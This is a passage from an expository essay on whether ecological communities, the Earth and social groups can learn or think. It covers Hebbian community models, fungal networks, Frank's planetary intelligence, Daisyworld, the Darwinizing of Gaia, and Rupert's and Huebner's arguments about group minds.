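Selection weakens the competition between A and B in proportion to 5 × 5 = 25 in a wet period and 2 × 2 = 4 in a dry one, for a total of 29. For A and C, the figure is 5 × 2 = 10 in each period, for a total of 20. Since A's total competition has to stay at 1.8, its competition with B falls, and its competition with C and with D rises by half as much each. Suppose that after many wet and dry periods, the strength of competition has fallen to 0.36 within each pair and risen to 0.72 between species in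 different pairs.

Suppose the climate is now neutral, with every carrying capacity at 10, and the community restarts with A at a density of 10 and a trace of the other three. B grows at 64 per cent of its maximum rate (1 − 0.36 × 10/10), and C and D at only 28 per cent, so B becomes abundant first. Once A and B have settled at about 7.4 each, the growth rate of C and D is slightly negative (1 − 0.72 × 14.7/10 = −0.06), and they die out. Starting mostly with A has brought back the wet-period community, although the climate no longer favours it. Starting mostly with C would bring back the dry-period pair. With the original strengths of 0.6, all four species would have ended up at about 3.6 whichever came first.

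Power and colleagues simulated 400 species in the same way. They drew the species as a grid of 20 by 20 pixels, so that the species favoured by a hot climate formed one picture and those favoured by a cold one formed another. After hundreds of rounds of evolution in alternating climates, the community had two stable states, which matched the two pictures. Like a neural network trained by Hebb's rule, it restored a whole picture from a small part, repaired scrambled versions, and settled on the nearer picture when it started from a mixture of 55 per cent one and 45 per cent the other.

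The community also responded differently to a gradual change in climate. Before the links evolved, it shifted in proportion to the change. Afterwards, it stayed in the hot state well past the midpoint and then switched abruptly.

This memory doesn't last in the simulation. Selection keeps reinforcing the community's current state until a change of climate can no longer shift it. In the four-species example, by the time the strengths reach 0.2 within pairs and 0.8 between them, A and B stay in place even in a dry period, and the other memory is lost. In the long run of the 400-species simulation, the surviving memory decayed too.

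### Whether real ecosystems do this

Power and colleagues' results come from algebra and simulation, and the simulation depends on some generous assumptions. There are no predators, every species affects each competitor exactly as much as that competitor affects it, and each link can evolve independently of the others. Ricard Solé, a physicist and biologist who reviewed the paper, objected that such symmetry is the exception in nature, and that without it ecosystems and neural networks can oscillate or become chaotic. Power and colleagues replied that Hebb's rule still follows from selection when the links are unequal. That is correct, but it doesn't show that such an ecosystem could still store pictures, which the team simulated only with symmetric links.

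Experiments with plants support the first step. *Rapid transgenerational adaptation in response to intercropping reduces competition* reports that crops competed less after their parents had grown in mixtures. Chen, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found in *Drought-exposure history increases complementarity between plant species* that species with a history of drought complemented each other better in a later drought. Neither study shows a community returning to an earlier composition from a fragment of it, and biologists have not yet shown this in any real ecosystem.

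Finding the pattern of links expected from learning would not show that an ecosystem had learned either. *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities* (2016) examines communities that form as species arrive and some fail to persist. Among the survivors, the average strength of a link depends on the product of the two species' abundances, much as it would under Hebb's rule. But no link has changed, and the pattern comes from which species survived.

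### Selecting whole ecosystems

Hebb's rule works without any reward, but an experimenter can supply one by deciding which communities reproduce. In *Artificial ecosystem selection* (2000), William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew small plants in pots of sterilised soil mixed with a little living soil. They started each new set of pots with soil from the pots that had grown the heaviest plants, and kept a second line going with soil from the pots that had grown the lightest. The two lines came to differ, so a community of soil microbes could pass on its effect on plants.

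Attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, a meta-analysis, found a positive effect in 8 of 13 experiments, but the average effect was not significantly different from zero. If positive and negative effects were equally likely, at least 8 of 13 experiments would show a positive effect about 29 per cent of the time. Several experiments lacked a proper control, such as a line in which the researchers picked the parent communities at random, and 13 experiments are too few to rule out a modest effect.

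Some later experiments succeeded, including the one in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*. Lee, Shou and Park (2025) found in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition* that the result depends on both the starting and target mixtures of microbes, which may help explain why the record is so uneven.

These experiments show that a community can inherit a useful property. They are weaker evidence that it learns, because the experimenter defines success and selects the communities. Selection may sometimes happen naturally. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* recounts a suggestion by Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober about beetles that carry mites, nematodes and microbes from one patch of food to the next. A beetle carrying helpful species does better and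 spreads them further, but forests and lakes rarely have a carrier like this.

### Fungal networks in forests

The best-known claim about forests is that trees communicate. Most trees have mycorrhizal fungi on their roots, which supply nutrients from the soil in return for sugar. When one fungus joins the roots of two or more plants, ecologists call the connection a common mycorrhizal network. In *Inter-plant communication through mycorrhizal networks mediates complex adaptive behaviour in plant communities*, Gorzelak, Asay and colleagues (2015) compare these networks to neural networks and describe trees as exchanging nutrients and defence signals through them, which they call "tree talk".

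Much of this rests on work by Suzanne Simard, a Canadian forest ecologist and one of Gorzelak's co-authors. In a field experiment published in 1997, she and her colleagues grew seedlings of paper birch, Douglas fir and western redcedar together, gave them carbon dioxide containing rare isotopes of carbon, and traced where the carbon went. Birch and fir can share the same fungi, but cedar associates with a different type, so it could not join their network and served as a comparison. Carbon passed between birch and fir, and cedar picked up about 18 per cent as much. Simard concluded that some carbon travels through the soil and the rest mainly through the fungi.

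There is less evidence that trees warn each other. In a greenhouse experiment published in 2015, Simard and others damaged Douglas fir seedlings and found that neighbouring pine seedlings produced more defensive enzymes.

In 2023 three specialists in these fungi, Justine Karst, Melanie Jones (one of Simard's co-authors in 1997) and Jason Hoeksema, published a critique of how scientists and journalists had used such findings. They judged that field studies were too few, too variable and too open to other explanations to show that the networks are widespread in forests or that seedlings grow better because of them. They found no published evidence that mature trees favour their own offspring through the networks. They also found that unsupported claims in later papers citing the field studies had doubled in 25 years.

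Simard, Ryan and Perry (2025), in *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks*, reject most of this. They say that the critics chose 18 studies by subjective criteria and counted each year of each paper's citation record separately, which raised the sample to 273. They also defend the cedar comparison, arguing that if cedar received less carbon only because its roots gathered less from the soil, it would have had to gather about a fifth as much as its neighbours, which is unlikely for equally vigorous seedlings.

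The complaint about the sample applies to the citation figures but not to the question about trees. The cedar argument is more relevant, but cedars differ from firs in more than their networks, so their roots and fungi might take up less of this particular carbon for other reasons. A better-controlled test would compare plants of one species with and without the fungal connection.

One such test used ribwort plantain, a small herb. In *The influence of mycorrhizal hyphal connections and neighbouring plants on Plantago lanceolata*, the researchers grew each plant inside a mesh core that let fungal threads through, and rotated some of the cores to break the threads. Plants in the undisturbed cores did better, but their weight did not depend on whether they had neighbours outside the core, or on which species the neighbours were. So the plants seem to have gained from the fungi's reach into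 the soil, not from being joined to other plants. A potted herb is a poor model for a fir in a forest, but the result shows how a real benefit from fungal threads could be mistaken for help from a neighbouring plant.

The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. In the same year as the critique, Hoeksema also co-authored a defence of carbon transfer between trees, *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees* (Klein, Rog and colleagues, 2023). Rillig, Lehmann and colleagues argue that the usual definition of a network, which requires an unbroken fungal link between plants, covers only one case of a broader phenomenon. *Fungi between threat and promise*, a recent review, accepts that the networks exist but argues that stricter experiments are needed before anyone generalises about what they do.

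Even if Simard is right that trees send each other carbon and warnings through fungal networks, the forest might not learn anything. Telephone lines carry messages without learning from them. For the forest to learn, its network would have to change with use in a way that altered what the forest did later.

*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) discusses experiments in which a fungus's threads kept a bias towards a place where the fungus had earlier found food. That memory belongs to one fungus, and crediting it to the forest requires a further argument.

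### Learning or merely changing

The evidence needed to show that an ecosystem learns depends on how strictly learning is defined. Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026), in *Training Ecosystems*, define memory as responding differently to a stimulus because of past exposure to it. They simulated two species using Lotka–Volterra equations, with links between the species that never change, then repeatedly added extra animals of one species and timed each recovery. Across about 220,000 combinations of settings, recovery slowed with repetition in 30 per cent, which they call sensitization, and sped up in 3 per cent, which they call habituation. These are psychologists' terms for growing more and less responsive. With settings from three published ecological models, two of lynx and hares and one of gut bacteria, the recovery time didn't change.

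By this definition, a mattress that springs back more slowly every year has a memory. Samanta and colleagues would accept this, since they expect learning to be nearly everywhere. But a definition this broad can't help decide whether a forest resembles a brain.

Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, set a stricter standard for learning. Clay keeps an imprint, but each new one spoils the one before. A system that stores relationships between its parts can hold several patterns at once, but in their view this is only memory unless the system can also generalise to cases it has never met. The simulated community of Power and colleagues is clearly better than clay, because it can store patterns for two climates at once. To meet the stricter standard, it would also have to do well in a new climate that resembled the old ones without repeating them.

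Power and colleagues suggest an experiment to look for the memory in a real community of microbes. Researchers would first start the community from many different mixtures and check that it always settled into the same state. Next they would change the temperature or the food supply to hold it in a different state for many generations, then restore the original conditions. If some starting mixtures now led to the second state, the community would have kept a trace of its past. Finally, they would put the evolved species back into the original community one at a time to see whether the memory lay in a single species or in the links among several. Bacteria can go through hundreds of generations in a few weeks, whereas the same experiment on a forest would take thousands of years.

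## The view that a living planet can be intelligent

Biologists can grow and compare many communities of microbes, but they know of only one planet with life on it, so anyone who thinks that the Earth is intelligent, or could become so, has to argue from a single case. The most developed argument comes from Frank and colleagues, who define an intelligent planet as one that acquires collective knowledge and applies it at the scale of the whole planet.

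Frank and colleagues are looking for knowledge that exists only at the scale of the whole planet, so a planet does not meet their definition just because clever creatures live on it. They count the international effort to save the ozone layer as only a first sign of planetary intelligence, because individual people and governments made the decisions. They also doubt that a benevolent dictator who ran the planet well would qualify, since control would still be local.

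Such knowledge might not require people. Frank and colleagues adopt a psychologist's definition of cognition, which covers how animals take in, process, store and act on information, and bacteria seem to do all of this. Many bacteria release a signalling molecule and switch on certain genes once enough of it has built up around them, so their behaviour depends on how many others are nearby. *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts in packs and uses chemicals to lure faster prey. Microbes also help to regulate the planet. Those that produce methane may help to keep oxygen below 30 per cent of the air. If microbes know something about their surroundings and together run feedbacks like this one, the biosphere may know something too. Frank and colleagues present this as a question worth asking, not as a finding.

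### Five properties of an intelligent planet

Frank and colleagues propose five properties that an intelligent planet should have. The first is emergence, in which the whole has a property that none of its parts has, and this property changes how the parts behave. Oxygen-rich air is an example. No single microbe could have produced it, and once it existed it let organisms get far more energy from their food.

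The second property is a flow of information through networks. A planet has a network of physical processes such as evaporation and weathering, life adds a network of chemical reactions, and industry adds another layer. Walker and others have found that the networks of reactions in cells, ecosystems and the whole biosphere share a structure that random networks lack.

The third property is that the information must mean something. The American engineer Claude Shannon developed a mathematical theory for measuring how much information a signal carries, whatever the signal is about. By that measure, a drop of sugar spreading through water carries information because the sugar is more concentrated towards the centre. Frank and colleagues hold that this difference in concentration means nothing until a cell detects it and follows it towards the food.

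Fourth, the planet should be a complex adaptive system, in which many partly independent agents interact to produce a pattern that then influences them. Following the computer scientist John Holland, they expect such a system to form boundaries that respond to signals, as a cell's membrane does when it lets some molecules in and keeps others out. They suggest that the ozone layer might be a simple boundary of this kind, since it depends on oxygen from living things and reacts to sunlight. They call the example highly speculative, and it is weak because a membrane helps a cell partly by opening and closing as the cell's needs change, and the ozone layer does nothing similar for the life below it.

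The last property is self-maintenance, or autopoiesis, a term from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A cell makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes it. If the process stops, the cell dies. A planet would have this property if its living systems kept producing the conditions they depend on.

### Why oxygen is a signal only where there is life

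The third property explains why Frank and colleagues treat oxygen differently on living and lifeless planets. A lifeless planet circling a small red star might have as much oxygen in its air as Earth. The amount could rise and fall, and each change would have chemical effects, but nothing there would use the oxygen level as a signal.

When oxygen levels change on a planet with life, some microbes switch to another way of getting energy and others die back. What they excrete changes as a result, which alters the air again. The response depends on which organisms have evolved so far, so the same change in oxygen could have different results at different times in the planet's history. Frank and colleagues conclude that the change in oxygen has meaning for the biosphere, and that the biosphere can reach states that chemistry alone would never have produced.

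The argument works well for cells. A bacterium that responds to falling oxygen has machinery for detecting it, and natural selection has kept that machinery because it helps the bacterium survive. It is harder to show that the biosphere also responds to a signal, because its response may be just the sum of what the cells do.

The bees in a swarm together set the number of scouts at a possible nest site and respond when it reaches a quorum, much as organisms together set the level of oxygen and respond to it. But scouts respond to a quorum because doing so has helped swarms find good homes, and nobody has shown that microbes respond to oxygen because doing so helps the biosphere.

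### Why today's Earth ranks below an older one

Frank and colleagues divide the history of a living planet into four stages:

- On a planet with an immature biosphere, life is present but has too little influence on the air, oceans and rock to shape how they change. The Earth was like this for much of its first two billion years.
- On a planet with a mature biosphere, life strongly affects the whole system, and its feedbacks may help to keep conditions stable. They put this change on Earth about 2.5 billion years ago, when oxygen became abundant.
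- On a planet with an immature technosphere, industry has become a planetary force, but its effects on the planet are unintended. This is the Earth today. (The technosphere is the planet's whole system of technology, including the transport, communication and government that keep it running.)
- On a planet with a mature technosphere, a civilization deliberately adjusts its activities to keep both itself and the biosphere going. No known planet has reached this stage.

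They rank today's Earth below a mature biosphere because it falls short on self-maintenance. It has emergence, networks, meaningful information and complex adaptive behaviour, but industry is damaging the conditions it depends on. People have altered more than half of the land surface and move roughly 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with a natural flow of about 1.1 million.

Frank and some of his colleagues express the danger as a ratio:

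γ = S P N / (B ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the birth rate without technology, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilization can tolerate. The ratio γ compares the time the population takes to grow with the time the climate takes to change. It doubles if emissions per person double or if the tolerable temperature change halves. When γ is above 1, the civilization changes the climate faster than the planet's own processes do. In one simulation that starts from the conditions of 1850, the climate crisis begins around 2800 and halves the population within three centuries. The model is too simple for its dates to be reliable, but it shows how a population's growth can cause its later decline.

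Frank and colleagues ranked the four stages without measurements, and they present the ranking as a sketch of how much of each property a planet has at each stage. The ranking also depends on treating self-maintenance as part of intelligence. People now know far more about the Earth than any earlier form of life did, and many of them know what their emissions are doing, so today's Earth would rank first if intelligence meant only acquiring knowledge. It ranks lower because the definition also requires a planet to apply what it knows. By that standard, microbes that know very little but keep the planet stable do better than a civilization that ignores its scientists.

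For the same reason, a mature biosphere's high rank depends on life keeping the planet stable. Since the 1970s, Lovelock and others had been trying to explain how life could do this.

### Daisyworld

The best-known explanation is a model of an imaginary planet, which Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, call Daisyworld. Its only plants are black daisies and white daisies, and its sun slowly brightens, as real stars like the Sun do. Daisies of both colours grow best at 22.5 °C and not at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C. Their growth rate is

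β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)²

where T is the temperature of the ground where they grow. The area a that each colour covers then changes according to

da/dt = a (xβ − 0.3)

where x is the fraction of the planet that is still bare and 0.3 is the death rate.

The colours matter because of albedo, the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. White daisies have an albedo of 0.75, bare ground 0.5 and black daisies 0.25, so ground under black daisies is warmer than the planet's average and ground under white daisies is usually cooler. In the model, the local temperature is

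T = Tₚ + 20 (A − Aᵢ)

where Tₚ is the planet's temperature, A is its average albedo and Aᵢ is the albedo of the daisies.

When the sun is dim, black daisies do better because they are warmer, and as they spread they warm the planet. When the sun is bright, white daisies do better and cool it. When both colours are present and their areas have stopped changing, xβ equals 0.3 for each. They share the same bare ground, so their growth rates are equal, and one colour is as far above 22.5 °C as the other is below it. By the last equation, their temperatures differ by 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 degrees. The black daisies are therefore at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is.

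The planet's own temperature is then 32.5 − 20A °C, where A is its average albedo. A brighter sun favours white daisies, which raises A and slightly cools the planet. With the model's usual settings, both colours can survive together while the sun brightens by more than 80 per cent. Over that range a lifeless planet would warm from about 5 °C to 51 °C, while Daisyworld cools from about 26 °C to 19 °C. When the sun is brighter still, only white daisies remain. Once they cover as much ground as they can, they cannot cool the planet any further, and eventually they all die and the temperature jumps.

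Each daisy in Daisyworld grows faster or slower depending on its own temperature, and nothing in the model predicts the outcome or sets a target for the planet. Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain in *Daisyworld* that Lovelock invented the model to show that regulation needs no planning by organisms. The model also undercuts the earlier claim he made with Margulis that regulation requires something able to sense a harmful trend.

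The regulation does not depend on the two colours having opposite effects. Watson and Lovelock tried a version in which white clouds form above the black daisies, so that both colours cool the planet. The white daisies die out, but the black ones still regulate the temperature. The daisies grow more slowly on either side of their best temperature, so any effect they have on the climate eventually slows their own spread. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) later found that mutation and natural selection can widen the range over which the planet regulates itself.

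Daisyworld therefore shows how life can produce regulation without purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that life on Earth does so. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, compares Daisyworld's regulation to the control of blood sugar by insulin and glucagon, two hormones with opposite effects. Natural selection gave the body this pair of hormones, but the modellers chose Daisyworld's pair of daisies. The colour that helps a daisy also helps the planet, and there is no general reason to expect the two benefits to coincide. Watson and Lovelock called the model a parable and thought that extending it to the Earth was still a tenuous step.

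### The evolutionary objection

The biologists who first attacked the Gaia hypothesis accepted that life had changed the Earth. In 1981 the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's first book on it. As Boyle recounts, Doolittle took Lovelock to mean that natural selection had shaped organisms to keep the planet comfortable, much as it has shaped bees to keep the hive at a steady temperature. That would require organisms that helped to maintain Gaia to leave more offspring than others, and Doolittle saw no reason why they would. The biologist Richard Dawkins made much the same objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982).

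Natural selection needs a population whose members differ in heritable ways that affect their survival and reproduction. The Earth has no offspring and does not compete with other planets. Some critics imagined a population of biospheres from which the badly regulated ones had disappeared, an idea that *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* describes as bordering on parody.

Selection among organisms does not solve the problem. Suppose a microbe uses energy to remove a harmful gas from the air. Every other microbe on Earth benefits, including rivals that do nothing to remove it. If the effort reduces the helpful microbe's growth by 1 per cent in each generation, these rivals will outnumber its descendants by about 23,000 to one after 1,000 generations.

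Gaia's supporters replied that most of the ways organisms change the planet put them at no disadvantage. Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, reports a consensus that Gaia must rest mainly on by-products of traits that evolved for other reasons. Oxygen, for example, is a waste product of photosynthesis. A microbe gains nothing by cheating if helping puts it at no disadvantage. But this does not explain why the by-products should add up to a stable planet rather than a ruined one.

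It also means giving up the idea that the purpose of the by-products is regulation. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, illustrate the difference between an effect and a function with the bird of paradise's courtship dance. The dance attracts both mates and predators, but only attracting mates is its function, because that is why it evolved. Likewise, planetary regulation would have a purpose only if it had evolved or lasted because it was good for the biosphere as a whole.

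### Selection by survival alone

Doolittle has since become one of the main defenders of the view he attacked. In a 2014 paper he argued that natural selection does not need reproduction, because some things last longer than others.

Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and on 100 of them the organisms happen to produce a stabilizing feedback. Life on those 100 has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each billion years, and life on the others has a 50 per cent chance. After four billion years, about 66 of the 100 and 56 of the other 900 still have life. The share of living planets with the feedback has risen from a tenth to more than half, although no planet has reproduced or competed with another.

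Hermida and Okasha accept that this could be real natural selection, and that the feedback could then have a function for the biospheres that have it. But this kind of selection changes which biospheres remain, and does not explain how any of them acquired the feedback. It would explain why stabilizing feedbacks are common in the universe, but not why the Earth has one.

They also point out that nobody could tell selection from luck by looking at a single planet. If you flip a slightly biased coin once and it lands heads, you can't tell whether the bias was responsible. Life on Earth may have lasted because of its feedbacks, or it may have had them and survived by chance. We could not have found ourselves on a planet where life had died out, so life's survival here is weak evidence either way.

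In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) looks for the missing population in the Earth's past. He starts from the last universal common ancestor, the cell or population of cells from which all known life descends. Other lines of cells must have lived at the same time, but all died out. He suggests that our line won because of features its members shared, such as the ability to eat one another and exchange genes. The extinct lines would then be the population that Gaia had seemed to lack, and Gaia, or at least its living part, would be the winner.

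This argument works better for the early Earth than for later periods. Hermida and Okasha reply that any rival lines must have disappeared very early, long before most of the features the Gaia hypothesis tries to explain. Selection among those lines could not have favoured feedbacks that did not yet exist.

Doolittle's other proposal is that natural selection acts on cycles, such as the one that moves nitrogen between air, soil and living things. The microbes that carry out each step change over time while the cycle goes on, which he sums up as "It's the song, not the singer(s)". There are several cycles, so they can be counted as a population. But it is hard to say when two cycles are rivals and when they are parts of one larger system, and if all the cycles together make up a single Gaia, the population again has only one member.

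Selection by survival could produce purpose if there were many living planets, but for the Earth alone it explains neither how the planet came to regulate itself nor what that regulation might be for.

### Resetting until something lasts

A different reply does without a population. Lenton, Daines and colleagues, in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018), base it on the homeostat, a machine that the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s from four wartime bomb-navigation devices. The homeostat had to keep four quantities within set limits. Whenever one went out of range, the machine rewired itself at random until it reached an arrangement that kept all four in range.

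The planetary version begins when organisms evolve a new ability that changes their surroundings. If the change is good for them, they multiply, and their growing effect may push conditions past the point that suits them best. Further growth then makes conditions worse, which slows the growth and can hold the planet in a stable state. If the change is bad from the start, the planet may lose nearly all its life, for example by freezing over almost completely. A few organisms survive in refuges such as hot springs, spread again when conditions improve, and evolve something new. Stable states last longer than unstable ones, so the planet probably spends most of its time in a stable state.

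Suppose each new arrangement has a 20 per cent chance of being stable, a 5 per cent chance of killing everything and a 75 per cent chance of collapsing and starting again. On average, the planet would go through four arrangements before becoming stable or losing all its life, and it would become stable in 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80 per cent of cases. The real chances are unknown, but the example shows that a blind search can usually find stability if collapses are seldom fatal.

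This process produces regulation without purpose, and the regulation may not be very good. Lenton and colleagues describe it as "satisficing rather than optimising", since it stops at the first arrangement that lasts. On its own, it also gives no reason to expect the next stable state to be better than the last.

Hermida and Okasha do not think that repeated resetting is natural selection. They borrow an example from the American philosopher Elliott Sober, in which all the children in a class are good at music. This could be because each child had years of training, or because the school admitted only children who had passed a difficult music exam. The training would explain how individual children changed, while the exam would explain why the class contains these children and not others. Natural selection works like the exam, but repeated resetting works like the training because it explains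 how one planet changed.

For that reason they conclude that the original critics of Gaia were basically right. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who support Gaia, reply in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that the label does not matter. Nobody asks biologists to derive evolution from particle physics before accepting it. In their view, a theory of Gaia has to be consistent with natural selection, as it does with gravity, but it does not have to be derived from natural selection.

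Arthur and Wilkinson are right that resetting could explain regulation whether or not it counts as Darwinian selection. But if resetting isn't selection, the regulation does not exist for the sake of the biosphere, and the best reason to say the Earth has a goal is gone.

### Planets that remember

Ashby's machine kept nothing from one rewiring to the next, but organisms that survive a disaster still have their genes. Lenton argues that this kind of memory allows stability to improve over time.

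He explains it with a gas molecule that wanders at random through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. If the boxes have volumes of 1, 10 and 100, the molecule will eventually spend about 90 per cent of its time in the largest one, because it has the most space. A large, diverse biosphere is like a large box because many more combinations of organisms could make it up. A planet should therefore drift towards such states and leave them less and less often. Life can also make new boxes, for example by evolving a better form of photosynthesis. Arthur and Arwen Nicholson, who developed the idea, call it "entropic Gaia".

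Several simulations behave this way. In one, called Tangled Nature, species evolve, help or harm one another, and can raise or lower the number of individuals their world can support. Groups of species that improve the environment reach larger populations, which makes them harder to disrupt. New species still cause sudden collapses and rearrangements, but less and less often.

Lenton and colleagues describe a less safe simulated world, called Greenhouse World, in which organisms change the global temperature and new species arrive from time to time. It typically settles into a stable state between 10 and 30 times before a newcomer sets off a runaway change that kills everything. In 2018 Nicholson, Lenton and others simulated whole planets with evolving microbes in a model called ExoGaia. The title of their paper refers to "Gaian bottlenecks", the idea that life has to bring its planet's climate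 under some control or die out.

One simulation comes closer to showing purpose. It models connected flasks, each with its own temperature and community of microbes. Communities that make their flask more comfortable become denser, so more of their members drift into neighbouring flasks, and the whole set becomes better regulated. This is selection among many communities, so a community's effect on its flask could have a function in the same sense as the bird of paradise's dance.

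Selection between communities works only where conditions differ from place to place and the mixing between places is neither too strong nor too weak. Oxygen and carbon dioxide spread through the whole atmosphere, so a community that improved the air would help all the others equally. Lenton and colleagues describe the world as a single flask for these gases. Any purpose would belong to the local communities, not to the planet.

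### Evidence from the Earth and other planets

If someone sealed a sample of the Earth's air in a container with some rock for 10,000 years, its composition would change considerably, because only living things keep the gases in their present proportions. A sample from Mars would hardly change. Lovelock took this difference as a sign of life, and there is a good case that he was right. But the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell, whose criticisms Boyle summarizes, points out that it shows only that life affects the air, which life could do without regulating anything.

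Tyrrell adds that new forms of life have been at least as likely to make the planet worse for other organisms as to make it better. A slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably support more plant growth, so life does not seem to have set the temperature or the carbon dioxide at the best level for itself. The Earth has also frozen over almost completely more than once, and he thinks luck played a large part in life's survival. Supporters of Gaia answer that imperfect regulation is still regulation, and that it has improved with time. Boyle asks how anyone should weigh growing diversity, which counts in Gaia's favour, against mass extinctions.

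Lenton finds the record consistent with entropic Gaia. Most of the basic ways microbes get energy had evolved by about three billion years ago, and new ones appeared more slowly after that. Extinction rates between mass extinctions have fallen since animals and plants became common in the fossil record. But he admits it is hard to say whether stability has increased over all of Earth's history, partly because the number of outside shocks, such as meteorite impacts, has changed too. Observers on a planet where life had survived by luck would also expect to see this trend, because creatures able to study it could only have evolved where life had lasted.

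Finding more living planets would help test whether life stabilizes its planet. A star like the Sun brightens as it ages, so the region around it where water can stay liquid moves outwards, and planets on the inner edge become too hot. Astronomers should find biospheres spread evenly across that region if they usually die young, but crowded towards the inner edge if they tend to stabilize their planets and survive to old age. The strongest evidence for stabilization would be living planets so close to their star that chemistry alone could not have kept them cool. Even these would not show that a planet is intelligent, because simple feedback, like that of the daisies in the Daisyworld model, could explain them.

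## The view that calling these systems minds explains nothing

Simple feedback could explain how a planet stays cool, and sceptics think an equally simple explanation is enough for insect colonies and companies. They doubt that a group itself believes, wants or remembers anything when its members solve a problem together.

### Rupert's argument

People often talk as if companies had minds. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert takes the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" and asks what the company's intention could explain. Suppose Microsoft hires someone called Sally, who gets a letter, an office key and regular pay. She gets them because the members of a hiring committee voted for her, somebody wrote the letter, and these people talked to one another. Their actions fully explain Sally's job, so an intention of Microsoft's own would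 add nothing to the explanation.

Rupert argues that if group states add nothing to our explanations, and nobody has an independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they do not exist. He considers only cognitive states, which help to produce intelligent behaviour, and leaves out consciousness because he thinks including it would make his case too easy.

Facts about many employees could still make the sentence about Microsoft true. In the same way, facts about many families make it true that the average American family had about 3.14 members in 2000, though no actual family had 3.14.

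One objection is that the same argument would show that people have no beliefs, since neurons explain what a person does, at least in principle. Rupert replies that each of us has evidence from our own case that we have beliefs. He puts more weight on a second reply, that beliefs and neurons belong to different sciences, and psychologists find patterns in behaviour that neuroscientists cannot easily state in their own terms. A company's beliefs and its employees' beliefs would both belong to psychology, so once the employees' beliefs explain the outcome, the company's are redundant.

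He applies the same reasoning to animals. When 80 per cent of the food is in one place and 20 per cent in another, roughly 80 per cent of the animals often gather at the first. The flock's distribution is the sum of what the birds do separately, because a single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found in each place. If a hundred great tits each spend 80 per cent of their time at the first place, there will usually be between 72 and 88 birds there at any moment.

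The argument is strongest for the great tits, because birds that ignored one another would do just as well. Scouts in a honey bee swarm, however, constantly influence one another, so nobody can predict the swarm's choice by adding up what each scout would do alone. Rupert can reply that communication is among the things that already explain a group's behaviour without a group mind. He regards the question as empirical, and in *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005) he allowed that group minds might yet prove indispensable to explaining how groups behave.

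### Abilities that only a group has

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, look for abilities that depend on how a group is organised. Unlike the weight of a pile of stones, which stays the same however they are arranged, a group's ability to remember things or solve problems can change when the same people interact in a different pattern, so it isn't a simple sum of the members' abilities. They also hold that anyone who rules out thinking above the level of the individual has to explain why.

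Choice overload in ants is an example. Sasaki and colleagues note that a lone ant chooses much worse among four good nests and four poor ones than between one good nest and one poor one, while colonies do equally well in both cases.

A group can also do better for simpler reasons. Bose, Reina and Marshall (2017), in *Collective decision-making*, warn that a large shoal of fish may choose well because each fish performs better around others, or because a large shoal is more likely to include a good decision-maker that the others follow. They think comparisons with a single animal make most sense for tightly integrated groups such as insect colonies.

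Rupert could accept that organisation matters and still see no need for group mental states. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* distinguishes shared problem-solving from thinking by a group. Several people may pool their knowledge to solve a problem without the group itself thinking. To think, the group would need states that are about something in their own right, as beliefs are, whereas words on a page are about something only because people read them that way.

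Bryce Huebner, an American philosopher, defends group minds but rejects most of the usual candidates. According to a review of his book *Macrocognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a group has no mind of its own if it merely carries out the plans of a few powerful people, or if its behaviour follows from simple rules that each member obeys. The second condition excludes termite colonies, because the rules each termite follows are enough to explain the nest.

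Huebner also excludes groups that only add up judgements their members have already made. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, shares in four of the companies involved fell sharply. Three of the companies' shares steadied during the day, but shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty booster rocket, kept falling. The writer James Surowiecki described this as a judgement by the stock market. Huebner thinks the traders' own judgements explain it.

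To pass Huebner's test, a group needs specialised parts that work on separate pieces of a problem and combine their results into something more complex. His best human candidates are teams of crime scene investigators and the large collaborations of particle physics, and he is cautious even about those. He counts a honey bee colony as a minimal mind. Its states are what philosophers call pushmi-pullyu representations, which both report a fact and prompt an action. A bee's dance, for example, indicates where a site is and sends other bees there.

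The bees may not pass Huebner's own test, because each scout also follows fairly simple rules. A defender of the swarm could argue that the changing number of scouts at each site represents how good the site is and guides the swarm. But a half-built termite nest also guides the next termite's work, so the two cases are hard to distinguish.

Other philosophers dispute Rupert's premise that an explanation without group minds is simpler. Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, argue that a company's beliefs would be the same kind of thing as a person's, so accepting them adds more examples of a kind psychologists already recognise, but no new kind.

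Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, casts doubt on whether a company's beliefs are the same kind of thing as a person's. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, and "belief" may likewise cover two different things. A person's beliefs are connected to hope, fear, perception and memory, and a company has nothing like that whole set of connected states. Economists might find it very useful to talk about a company's "beliefs", but that wouldn't show that the company has a mind.

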